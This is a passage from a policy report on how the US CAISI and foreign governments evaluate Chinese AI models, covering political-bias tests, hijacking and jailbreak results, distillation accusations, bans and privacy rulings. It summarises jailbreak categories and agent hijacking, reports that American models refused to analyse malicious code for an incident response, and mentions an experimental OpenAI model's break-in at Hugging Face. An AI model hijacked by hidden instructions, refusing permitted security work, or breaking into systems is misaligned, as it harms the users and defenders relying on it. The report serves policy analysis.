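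Comparing models with each other, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum do, avoids the need for a judge, but the result depends on which models are compared. Most of their comparison models were Western, and they warn that a different set could give different results. If seven of the eight models were Chinese and evasive, the one that gave a plain account of Tiananmen would have the highest deviation. The method also can't detect a slant that all the models share. Their results on US politics therefore show that R1 answers much as Western models do, but not whether those answers are neutral.

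American models are also an imperfect baseline for measuring Chinese narratives. The American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses* collects coverage of the think tank's finding that popular chatbots show signs of bias toward Beijing. Several called the Tiananmen massacre an "incident" or "clash" and omitted the killing of civilians. The think tank suspects that these models learned from material China spread online. If so, the American rate of 2 to 3 percent includes some Chinese influence, and a model can pick up party narratives without a censor.

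In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a critic of the DeepSeek evaluation, argues that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese law will reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this is neither surprising nor a security vulnerability. Hartford is right that bias is different from agent hijacking, since it gives an attacker no access to anything. But bias is still a defect that can matter to a buyer, especially one building a search engine or a tutor for schoolchildren.

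### Are American models tested for American bias?

CAISI also put its questions to American models, but the questions were about Chinese narratives, so they only show whether GPT-5 repeats the Chinese government's line. CAISI has published no test of whether American models echo the US government on, for example, the Iraq War or surveillance by the National Security Agency.

Academic tests can be lopsided in the same way. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is otherwise carefully designed. Its researchers turned Chinese-language news into open-ended questions, removed the names, dates and places, and put the questions to R1 and an OpenAI model in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. But they scored the answers only for Chinese propaganda and anti-American sentiment, so a model that repeated American propaganda or was hostile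 to China would not be marked down for it.

The US government addresses slant in American models through an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", and it presents diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology to keep out. The order covers American and foreign developers alike. It works through purchasing contracts, and vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. American developers therefore mostly have to supply documents, because the order doesn't require any government laboratory to measure slant, as one did when it tested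 Chinese models and published their scores.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a common standard that every model, American or foreign, would have to pass. One of its criteria would be ideological alignment "with a foreign adversary". An American model that repeated every claim of the US government would meet that criterion, so applying it to every model would not make it neutral. A more even test would ask every model about the official positions of both Beijing and Washington, using a list of each, and have people from other countries grade the answers.

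Jiralerspong and Bricken came closer to this because they did not start from a list. The comparison that found party alignment in Qwen also found a feature in Llama that they named "American exceptionalism". When they strengthened it, Llama asserted American superiority. Subtracting it had no clear effect, so they did not show that it shapes Llama's normal answers. Still, the same procedure found a national slant in both a Chinese and an American model.

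### No bias tests in 2026

The published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no test of political bias, though both of CAISI's 2025 reports included one. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the change. Khanna (2026) complained of a "refusal to publish findings" on content manipulation and asked for an answer by 1 September on whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and agreement with party talking points. CAISI doesn't appear to have publicly explained the omission, or to have said whether it stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing them.

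Officials and commentators still describe current Chinese models as ideologically aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese law makes that likely. But CAISI's published evidence ends with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model released in November 2025.

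## How are the results presented, and what are they used for?

When the Commerce Department published CAISI's first evaluation of a Chinese developer in September 2025, it presented the results as a reason to avoid foreign AI in general, although the data came from three models made by one company. The government has since banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, apparently for reasons that CAISI's tests barely cover. American companies are still free to use Chinese models, and many do.

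### Lutnick's claims about DeepSeek

NIST announced the DeepSeek results with a statement from Lutnick, who called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The data support this for software engineering, hacking and security, but not for general knowledge, where DeepSeek V3.1 was only about one point behind.

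Lutnick then said the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". "Dangerous" is a defensible description of relying on DeepSeek's models of that time, at least for a company that lets an AI agent read its email. But CAISI had not tested any French or South Korean models, or models from any other Chinese developer. One such model, GLM-5.2, later withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. "Shortsighted" is a judgment about trade and dependence, which benchmarks don't measure.

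The announcement is also confusing about adoption. It lists adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lags, then reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Both can be true, since adoption can grow quickly from a low level. But someone who read only the headline findings might think developers were avoiding DeepSeek.

CAISI's later summaries are more restrained. In its key findings on GLM-5.2, CAISI called the model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released" and described its safeguards and security as "mixed".

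Criticizing the 2025 evaluation, Hartford argued that a Chinese slant is not a security flaw. Another critique, an article from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, pointed out that the cost comparison left out users who run DeepSeek's models on their own computers, and that the official price of newer DeepSeek models, which CAISI had not tested, was less than half that of the earlier ones.

The evaluation's defenders mostly want more evaluations like it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, uses CAISI's findings to argue that Chinese models' safeguards are "consistently weak", and criticizes the testing as slow and sporadic. In August 2026, Khanna also complained about findings that CAISI had not published.

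### Can an office that promotes American AI judge its rivals?

In the DeepSeek announcement, NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government and as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That role gives CAISI a motive to rate Chinese models poorly. CAISI also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their closed models, and they could withdraw that access after a harsh report. It has no such relationship with DeepSeek. Even if CAISI's staff measure everything honestly, they or their superiors could give a misleading impression by choosing what to test and when to publish.

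The department's leaders seem to control when results are published. According to the former official in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the leadership was indecisive. This delay doesn't look like a favor to American companies, since the results were probably bad for DeepSeek, but the same leaders could also hold back results that would embarrass an American developer.

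Several published findings favor Chinese models, which counts against this suspicion. Not all of them are good evidence of fairness, because Washington can use low scores to argue that Chinese AI is worse than American AI and high hacking scores to argue that it is dangerous. For example, CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models was awkward for anyone selling American models but helpful to anyone who wanted to restrict Chinese ones.

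Findings that support neither message are more informative. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American competitor on most benchmarks, that GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks, and that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated very few party talking points in Spanish or Arabic. Few outsiders would have noticed if it had left these out. UK AISI, which has no instruction to promote American companies, reached a similar result on GLM-5.2's hacking skills. The measurements therefore seem unbiased. Bias is more likely to enter through the choice of tests, the wording of announcements and the decision to publish.

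CAISI could remove much of the remaining doubt itself:

- It changed its set of benchmarks between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If it ran each new model on the old set as well, readers could see how much of a change in the gap came from the change of tests.
- It could let UK AISI rerun its private tests, and release its graded political answers and a separate safeguards score for gpt-oss.
- It could test every model for agreement with Washington's positions as well as Beijing's.
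- It could commit to publishing a fixed number of days after testing, whatever the result and whichever country the developer comes from.

A common standard for open-weight models would also help, since they are generally poorly evaluated. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers and others had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They checked for four practices suited to models that anyone can download and alter. Only one family met all four, and most met none. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government should include open-weight models in any AI risk review it sets up, and that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Such a rule would hold Chinese models to the same test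 as all others.

### What the government has decided

CAISI's methods could influence federal purchasing through an agreement it signed in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA buys goods and services for the whole government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate models' performance and security in agencies' real work, before and after deployment. GSA adds that the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement mentions China or excludes any developer. An agency that followed the guidelines might reject a model for being easy to hijack, but it would have to reject an American model for the same weakness.

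The Department of Homeland Security issued the ban on DeepSeek in late July 2026 and made it public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order requires 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove its software, including other companies' applications built on it.

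CAISI's results don't seem to have been the main reason for the ban. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* that the government cited "multiple threat vectors", such as servers in China and the chance that sensitive data could reach the Chinese state. CAISI's tests of downloaded weights could not address those two concerns. The department did not specify the security threats further, according to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026).

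The order also covers more than the concern about servers would justify, because an agency that ran a downloaded copy on its own machines would send nothing to China. CAISI's hijacking results would be a better argument for banning such copies, since a model that follows hidden instructions is a risk wherever it runs.

The ban is narrow in that it covers only one developer. Moonshot and Z.ai had both released stronger models than DeepSeek's by the time the ban became public. Reuters had also reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions that case.

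Officials considered broader measures in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. By then, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, one of three hard questions in Washington was whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios's reporting, lists options that included limits on government purchasing, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings, all meant to discourage companies from using the models without banning them outright.

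In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says that this would effectively block American access to their technology without a license. That is doubtful for open-weight models, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company. Z.ai is already on the list, but the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have still integrated its models, according to Just Security.

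Technology companies campaigned against the restrictions. A July industry letter defended open-weight models without mentioning China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that excellent open-source models "should be used". AsiaOne reported that by 20 November officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. The federal ban on DeepSeek and Z.ai's place on the Entity List are exceptions, but neither stops a private American company from running a Chinese model. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers, but no sanctions had followed.

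In November the administration was instead discussing a milder idea, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Congress advanced a similar measure in September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

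A disclosure rule would make CAISI's work more important. A customer learns little from a notice that a company uses Qwen unless someone has tested Qwen and published the results, and CAISI has never devoted an evaluation to it. The *Just Security* article makes the same general point about labels.

The article also describes how test results could support binding rules. The Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models under its program for technology supplied by foreign adversaries. It used this authority in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. That ban did not depend on how well the software worked, so a similar ban on Moonshot would need no testing. In January 2025 the department used the same authority to issue a rule on a whole category, Chinese connected cars.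 CAISI's results could help decide which models and uses a similar rule on AI should cover. *Just Security* prefers restrictions based on evidence, partly because they would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

### Six developers accused of distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning about distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The targets were versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

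The agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider would notice. The requests went through the American developers' own services, cloud companies, and resellers that automatically hide who is asking. This violates the American companies' terms of use. The advisory recommends that American developers detect such campaigns to copy their models, change how the models respond to them, and share what they learn. It does not advise companies deciding whether to use a Chinese model.

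Distillation affects how to interpret the capability lag. If Chinese developers depend on outputs from American models, they may be able to follow American developers closely but have trouble overtaking them, and the gap would widen if American companies cut off their access. Distillation doesn't make CAISI's scores wrong, though, because a model that learned to break into computers by imitating Claude is as useful to a criminal as one that learned some other way.

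It is unclear how much they depend on those outputs. The advisory, as Defense One describes it, gives the scale of the extraction but not its effect. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small part of the total. They could still be the most valuable part, since a model may learn more from a stronger model's worked solution than from an ordinary web page. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the two.

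### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. When they opened the investigation in April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already described Chinese models as posing national security risks.

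The committees used Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the companies, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They also consulted American frontier developers, who compete with Chinese developers. The committees describe no model tests of their own, so they rely on other people's tests, including CAISI's, for technical claims.

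The report's five findings, with the evidence that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes for each, are:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The top American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
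3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. American data-labeling firms also reportedly sell Chinese developers about $500 million of training data a year.
4. Beijing uses open release, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and developers have begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing, and Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. According to the report, an estimated $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

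The evidence from companies is the most useful part, because little of it was public before. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' machines, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash told the committees it had authorized 25 families of Chinese models for uses that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, a fact that became public only after an outside developer noticed.

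The distillation advisory does not fully support the third finding. It shows that Chinese companies copied from American models, but not that copying explains "much" of their progress.

The committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which spread through rural American networks because of its low prices until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. DoorDash's evidence doesn't fit this comparison well. One Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The comparison works better for hidden use, because a company can't replace a Chinese model it doesn't know it has. Cursor's customers were in that position with Composer 2. The committees propose a standard on where models come from and a list of the AI components in each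 product, which would address this problem directly.

Dependence could also grow as licenses change. Just Security reports that Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

Ordinary evaluations do miss differences in behavior. The committees cite findings like CrowdStrike's, which a standard coding benchmark would miss because it contains no politically sensitive prompts. But an American model could also have flaws that appear only under unusual conditions, and the committees offer no evidence that such flaws are rarer in American models.

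The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own recommendation to evaluate Chinese models systematically. If a bad result counts against a model but a good result is taken to mean only that the test missed something, no Chinese model can pass. Systematic evaluation would make more sense if the government said in advance which tests a model must pass and for what uses. It could add tests for suspected triggers, such as the names of persecuted groups, and run them on American models too.

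The report makes 12 recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Bot Mutiny adds that the committees would allow a narrow waiver from the federal ban. A separate group of recommendations calls for working with allies on lasting rules. Published tests would matter here because, as *Just Security* warns, a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to allied governments.

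The chairmen put building "the American alternative" first. On the day they published the report, they asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If the committees are right that companies choose Chinese models for price and quality, these measures may reduce the use of those models more than further warnings would.

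### Have the warnings changed what companies use?

There is little sign that CAISI's evaluations have reduced the use of Chinese models. The elevenfold rise in DeepSeek downloads came before CAISI published anything, so it shows only how popular the models already were. In August 2026, eleven months after the first evaluation, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. In October the top three were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne.

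These figures overstate Chinese models' share of overall AI use. A company that uses only OpenAI's models can buy access from OpenAI directly, so OpenRouter's customers probably lean toward cheaper and less familiar models. OpenRouter also ranks models by tokens, and people can afford to process more tokens with a cheap model. Downloads are hard to interpret because one company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day. The committees' 41 percent is a share of open-model downloads, so it excludes the closed models that most leading American developers sell.

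The trend is more informative than the levels, but it can't show what would have happened without CAISI's warnings. The warnings may have kept some companies away, while better models and lower prices could have attracted enough others to hide the effect.

Some users also have needs that the warnings don't address. Hall describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in summer 2026. Commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face chose a Chinese open-weight model that would analyze it. CAISI counts it as a weakness when a model helps with such code.

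Companies seem to take precautions. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, said it had "substantially retrained" Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and runs it on its own infrastructure. American hosting keeps customers' data out of China but doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't make the model harder to hijack. Retraining might do that and also reduce any political slant, but only new tests of the retrained model would show whether it had.

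Smaller companies may not have the means to run such tests, and their cloud providers often don't run them either. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, but it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security. CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Until providers adopt such practices, a small company that wants to know how a Chinese model behaves under attack has to rely largely on CAISI's reports and a few private studies, most of which cover older models than the one it plans to install.

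## How do other governments judge Chinese models?

Governments friendly to the United States began restricting DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its first evaluation. Most looked at DeepSeek's app or website and worried about where users' data went. CAISI tests downloaded weights, so its findings and theirs are mostly about different products.

These are some of the better-documented cases:

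| Government | Who judged | What they judged | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | data protection authority | DeepSeek's app and website | personal data |
| Australia, February 2025 | Home Affairs department | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | data that foreign authorities could demand |
| South Korea, February 2025 | intelligence service | DeepSeek's app | data, and answers about Korean culture |
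| South Korea, April 2025 | privacy regulator | DeepSeek's service | data sent abroad without consent |
| Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | DeepSeek's app | data sent to China |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | cybersecurity agency | DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface | Chinese law, weak app security |
| Taiwan, undated | cybersecurity institute | a downloaded DeepSeek model | jailbreaks |
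| Taiwan, November 2025 | intelligence agency | five Chinese apps | data, political content |
| Japan, October 2026 | AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | hacking ability |

### Is a Chinese origin a risk in itself?

Australia's stated reasons for banning DeepSeek from government systems concerned data collection and access, not how the model answers questions. The order, dated 4 February 2025 in the Australian Government's *Protective security directions under PSPF*, requires agencies to keep DeepSeek's products, apps and web services off their systems. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that Stephanie Foster, the head of the Home Affairs department, acted on advice from the intelligence agencies. She was concerned about how much data DeepSeek collects and that authorities could demand it without going through a court. Seventeen days later, Australia issued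 a similar order against Kaspersky's products.

The same reasoning would cover any Chinese AI service, but Australia applied it to one company. Western Australia issued a matching order for its own agencies and said its position did not extend to other AI products (WA Government, 2025). An agency there could therefore still consider a chatbot from Alibaba or Moonshot, although Chinese law applies equally to those companies.

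Canada took a milder step in the same week. Its chief information officer recommended that departments restrict the DeepSeek chatbot, which the government called a precaution to protect privacy, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of official reactions around the world.

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, made the fullest public case that a model's origin matters. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) begins with Chinese law. A 2017 law obliges every Chinese organization to support intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require technology companies to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid them from telling foreigners about the flaws. NÚKIB then lists flaws in DeepSeek's app. The iPhone version sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated cipher, with keys written into the program where an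 attacker could find them. The Android version did not check that it was connected to the right server, so someone on the same public Wi-Fi could intercept logins.

DeepSeek could fix these flaws in an update, but it would still be subject to Chinese law. In September, NÚKIB (2025) warned more broadly about sending any system or user data to China, and about equipment that Chinese companies manage remotely. NÚKIB therefore treats Chinese origin as a risk whenever the supplier keeps access to the data or the equipment.

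NÚKIB considers it "highly likely" that China will use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work. It cites Chinese hacking of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022 as evidence, but no case that involves DeepSeek. The agency also relied on classified information, so outsiders can't fully judge the evidence.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), treated DeepSeek much like any other foreign company that had broken the rules. The year before, it had inspected six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. PIPC official Nam Seok said that ChatGPT also sends data abroad and that DeepSeek was at fault for not telling users or getting their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete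 mishandled user information* (2025).

The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that one of them, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, also received the text users typed into the chatbot. The PIPC estimated that about 1.5 million users might be affected, which is probably too high. The service had about 50,000 users a day for a month, and the PIPC seems to have multiplied 50,000 by 30, which counts someone who used the app every day as 30 people.

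DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected Korean law, withdrew its app from Korean stores and stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate. It also let users keep their prompts out of training. It resumed downloads on 28 April 2025, ten weeks after suspending them. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says DeepSeek accepted the regulator's recommendations only in part. Meanwhile, several ministries, including those for defense and foreign affairs, had blocked DeepSeek on their own networks.

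Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also applied a law that covers companies of any nationality. It had blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI cooperated. In January 2025, DeepSeek replied to the Garante's questions by claiming that European law did not apply to it. The next day the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists breaches of the rules on transparency, security and legal basis. The order was still in force a year later. The companies' responses seem to explain most of the difference between the two cases, since DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and was soon available there again.

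Christakis and Raj suggest two reasons why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy. The South Korean regulator's threats were credible because it had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more. DeepSeek did comply with a narrow demand in Europe, appointing a representative in the European Union within a week of the Greek regulator's order to do so in May 2025.

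European law allows personal data to be sent to another country only if it stays as well protected there. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found no convincing evidence of such protection in China, where authorities have wide access to companies' data and foreign users have no effective way to object. In June 2025 the commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but neither company had removed it by January 2026.

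Christakis and Raj doubt that the commissioner chose the right legal ground. Under European guidelines, it is not a "transfer" when a foreign company collects data directly from its users, as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek would still have to keep the data secure and tell users what happens to it. Europe has raised the same concern about the United States. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending data there in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

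A hosted service's country of origin is a good reason for caution, because the provider has legal duties to its government and no test of the model's answers can show that the customer's data is safe. Origin is a much weaker reason for caution when the model runs on the customer's own machines.

### Does running a model locally remove the risk?

NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, thinks running DeepSeek's open models locally removes enough of the risk, provided they can't communicate with DeepSeek's servers. Its warning about DeepSeek doesn't apply to models run this way. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state devices at the same time, with the same exception (NÚKIB, 2025). Neither the warning nor the ban therefore covers the locally run models that CAISI tests.

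The exception requires a model's "entire source code" to be public and open to analysis. Taken strictly, this might exclude every large language model, because nobody can read weights like source code. NÚKIB presumably meant the exception to cover ordinary open-weight models, including DeepSeek's.

Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security's *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* reached the opposite conclusion. The institute tested a downloaded DeepSeek model with 500 jailbreak prompts of its own and recorded how often the model resisted each kind of attack:

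| Kind of attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| continuing a text the attacker has begun | 20–32% |
| hiding the request in program code | 40–50% |
| asking the model to play a role | 50–58% |
| posing as an administrator or regulator | 50–82% |

The institute judged the downloaded model riskier than the online version because the download had no separate safety filter. It told companies not to use the model in real applications and concluded by advising against any use.

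The results are a good reason not to run a public chatbot on the model without a filter, since any visitor could try to jailbreak it. They don't justify advising against every use. The institute contrasts DeepSeek with Meta, which publishes a free filter called Llama Guard, but a company can put Llama Guard or a similar filter in front of a DeepSeek model too. The report gives no scores for other open models, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's model did worse than its rivals. It also says Chinese authorities can demand data from servers, but that doesn't threaten a company running an offline copy.

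Whether a local copy is safe enough depends on what it does. A ministry that uses an isolated model to summarize its own documents faces little risk from jailbreaks or data collection. An agent that reads outside email could be hijacked wherever it runs. The Czech exception does not account for hijacking, and the Taiwanese test did not measure it. CAISI's hijacking results, which differ greatly between models, are more useful for judging such agents.

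India's government has taken a position close to the Czech one. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office computers because they put confidential documents at risk. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless said that India could host DeepSeek's open model on domestic servers after security checks, according to Christakis and Raj. These two statements are consistent if the government is worried about documents leaving the country, whether for China or the United States.

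Some Indians want a stricter policy. Two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek completely, calling it a threat to India's sovereignty. In October 2025 the judges asked the government how it planned to deal with the security and privacy risks.

Rules about local use do not protect a government from criminals who run the same weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute examined this danger in 2026 when it tested GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code. Japan had restricted its ministries' use of the DeepSeek chatbot in February 2025 over the handling of personal data, but the 2026 test is closer to UK AISI's risk-based work.

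### Are a chatbot's political answers the government's business?

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, published tests of five Chinese apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Two police and investigative agencies helped, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The tests measured the apps' security, using 15 indicators from the digital ministry's standard for mobile apps, and the content of their answers, using ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center.

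All five apps failed more than half of the 15 security indicators. Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8. Common faults included asking for the user's location, collecting screenshots and forcing users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. Neither the Taipei Times nor Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) gives results for an American or Taiwanese app. Many phone apps ask for a user's location, so the test shows that the Chinese apps broke the standard but not that they are worse than other apps.

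DeepSeek did best of the five apps but was the only one Taiwan had banned from government devices, according to both news reports. A few days later, deputy digital minister Isabel Hou told legislators that all government agencies were prohibited from using Chinese AI apps, the Taipei Times reported. Her statement conflicts with the earlier reports, unless she was referring to a more general rule on Chinese technology. Private citizens could still use all five apps, though Hou called a wider ban "an option to be considered".

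The bureau found that the apps' answers often took Beijing's side. One app said that the Chinese central government currently governs Taiwan, which is false, since Taiwan elects its own president and legislature. The bureau also counted "Taiwan is not a country" as disinformation. That label is harder to defend, because most governments, including the American one, don't recognize Taiwan as a state. As with CAISI's tests, the grader is a party to some of the disputes. The news reports give examples but no rates, so readers can't compare the five apps' political slant or set it against CAISI's percentages.

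Taiwan has a stronger reason than most countries to test Chinese models. Beijing claims Taiwan, and a chatbot that tells Taiwanese schoolchildren they already live under Beijing's rule supports that claim. The effect on the children is much the same whether or not anyone intended it.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service found a different kind of slant, in which DeepSeek's answer depended on the language of the question. When asked in Korean where kimchi comes from, DeepSeek called it a food that reflects Korean culture and history, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that kimchi comes from China. ChatGPT and CloverX, a Korean chatbot, did not change their answers in this way, according to *NIS*, an Asia Business Daily article on the findings. The tester doesn't have to decide who is right about kimchi, because a model that gives each audience the answer it would like to hear is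 unreliable either way. However, the example covers only one question.

The service had also sent government agencies a notice urging precautions, according to Interaksyon's *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek ‘excessively’ collects personal data* (2025). The service's claim that DeepSeek collects users' typing patterns may have been wrong. DeepSeek's privacy policy mentioned typing patterns, but the company later told the PIPC that it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data.

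NÚKIB wrote that DeepSeek's products spread pro-Chinese propaganda, but it put this point "beyond the justification" for its warning. The data protection authorities in Italy, Berlin and South Korea based their decisions on privacy law, which an answer about Tiananmen Square does not violate. Foster's quoted reasons in Australia were also about data.

Among these governments, those whose status or history China disputes gave the most weight to the models' political answers. The United States is unusual because it has no such dispute with China but has still told a technical agency to measure how closely the models agree with the Chinese Communist Party. A European regulator could leave schools, newspapers and customers to judge the models' political slant without denying that it exists.

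### The European Union's power over any model

European privacy law governs what a service does with people's data, so little of it applies to a company that runs Qwen on its own servers. The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves, wherever the developer is based, and gives the European Commission powers that CAISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

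The Commission has few people to use its enforcement powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The publicly known questions about safety incidents went to two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). American companies have therefore faced at least as much scrutiny under the law as Chinese ones.

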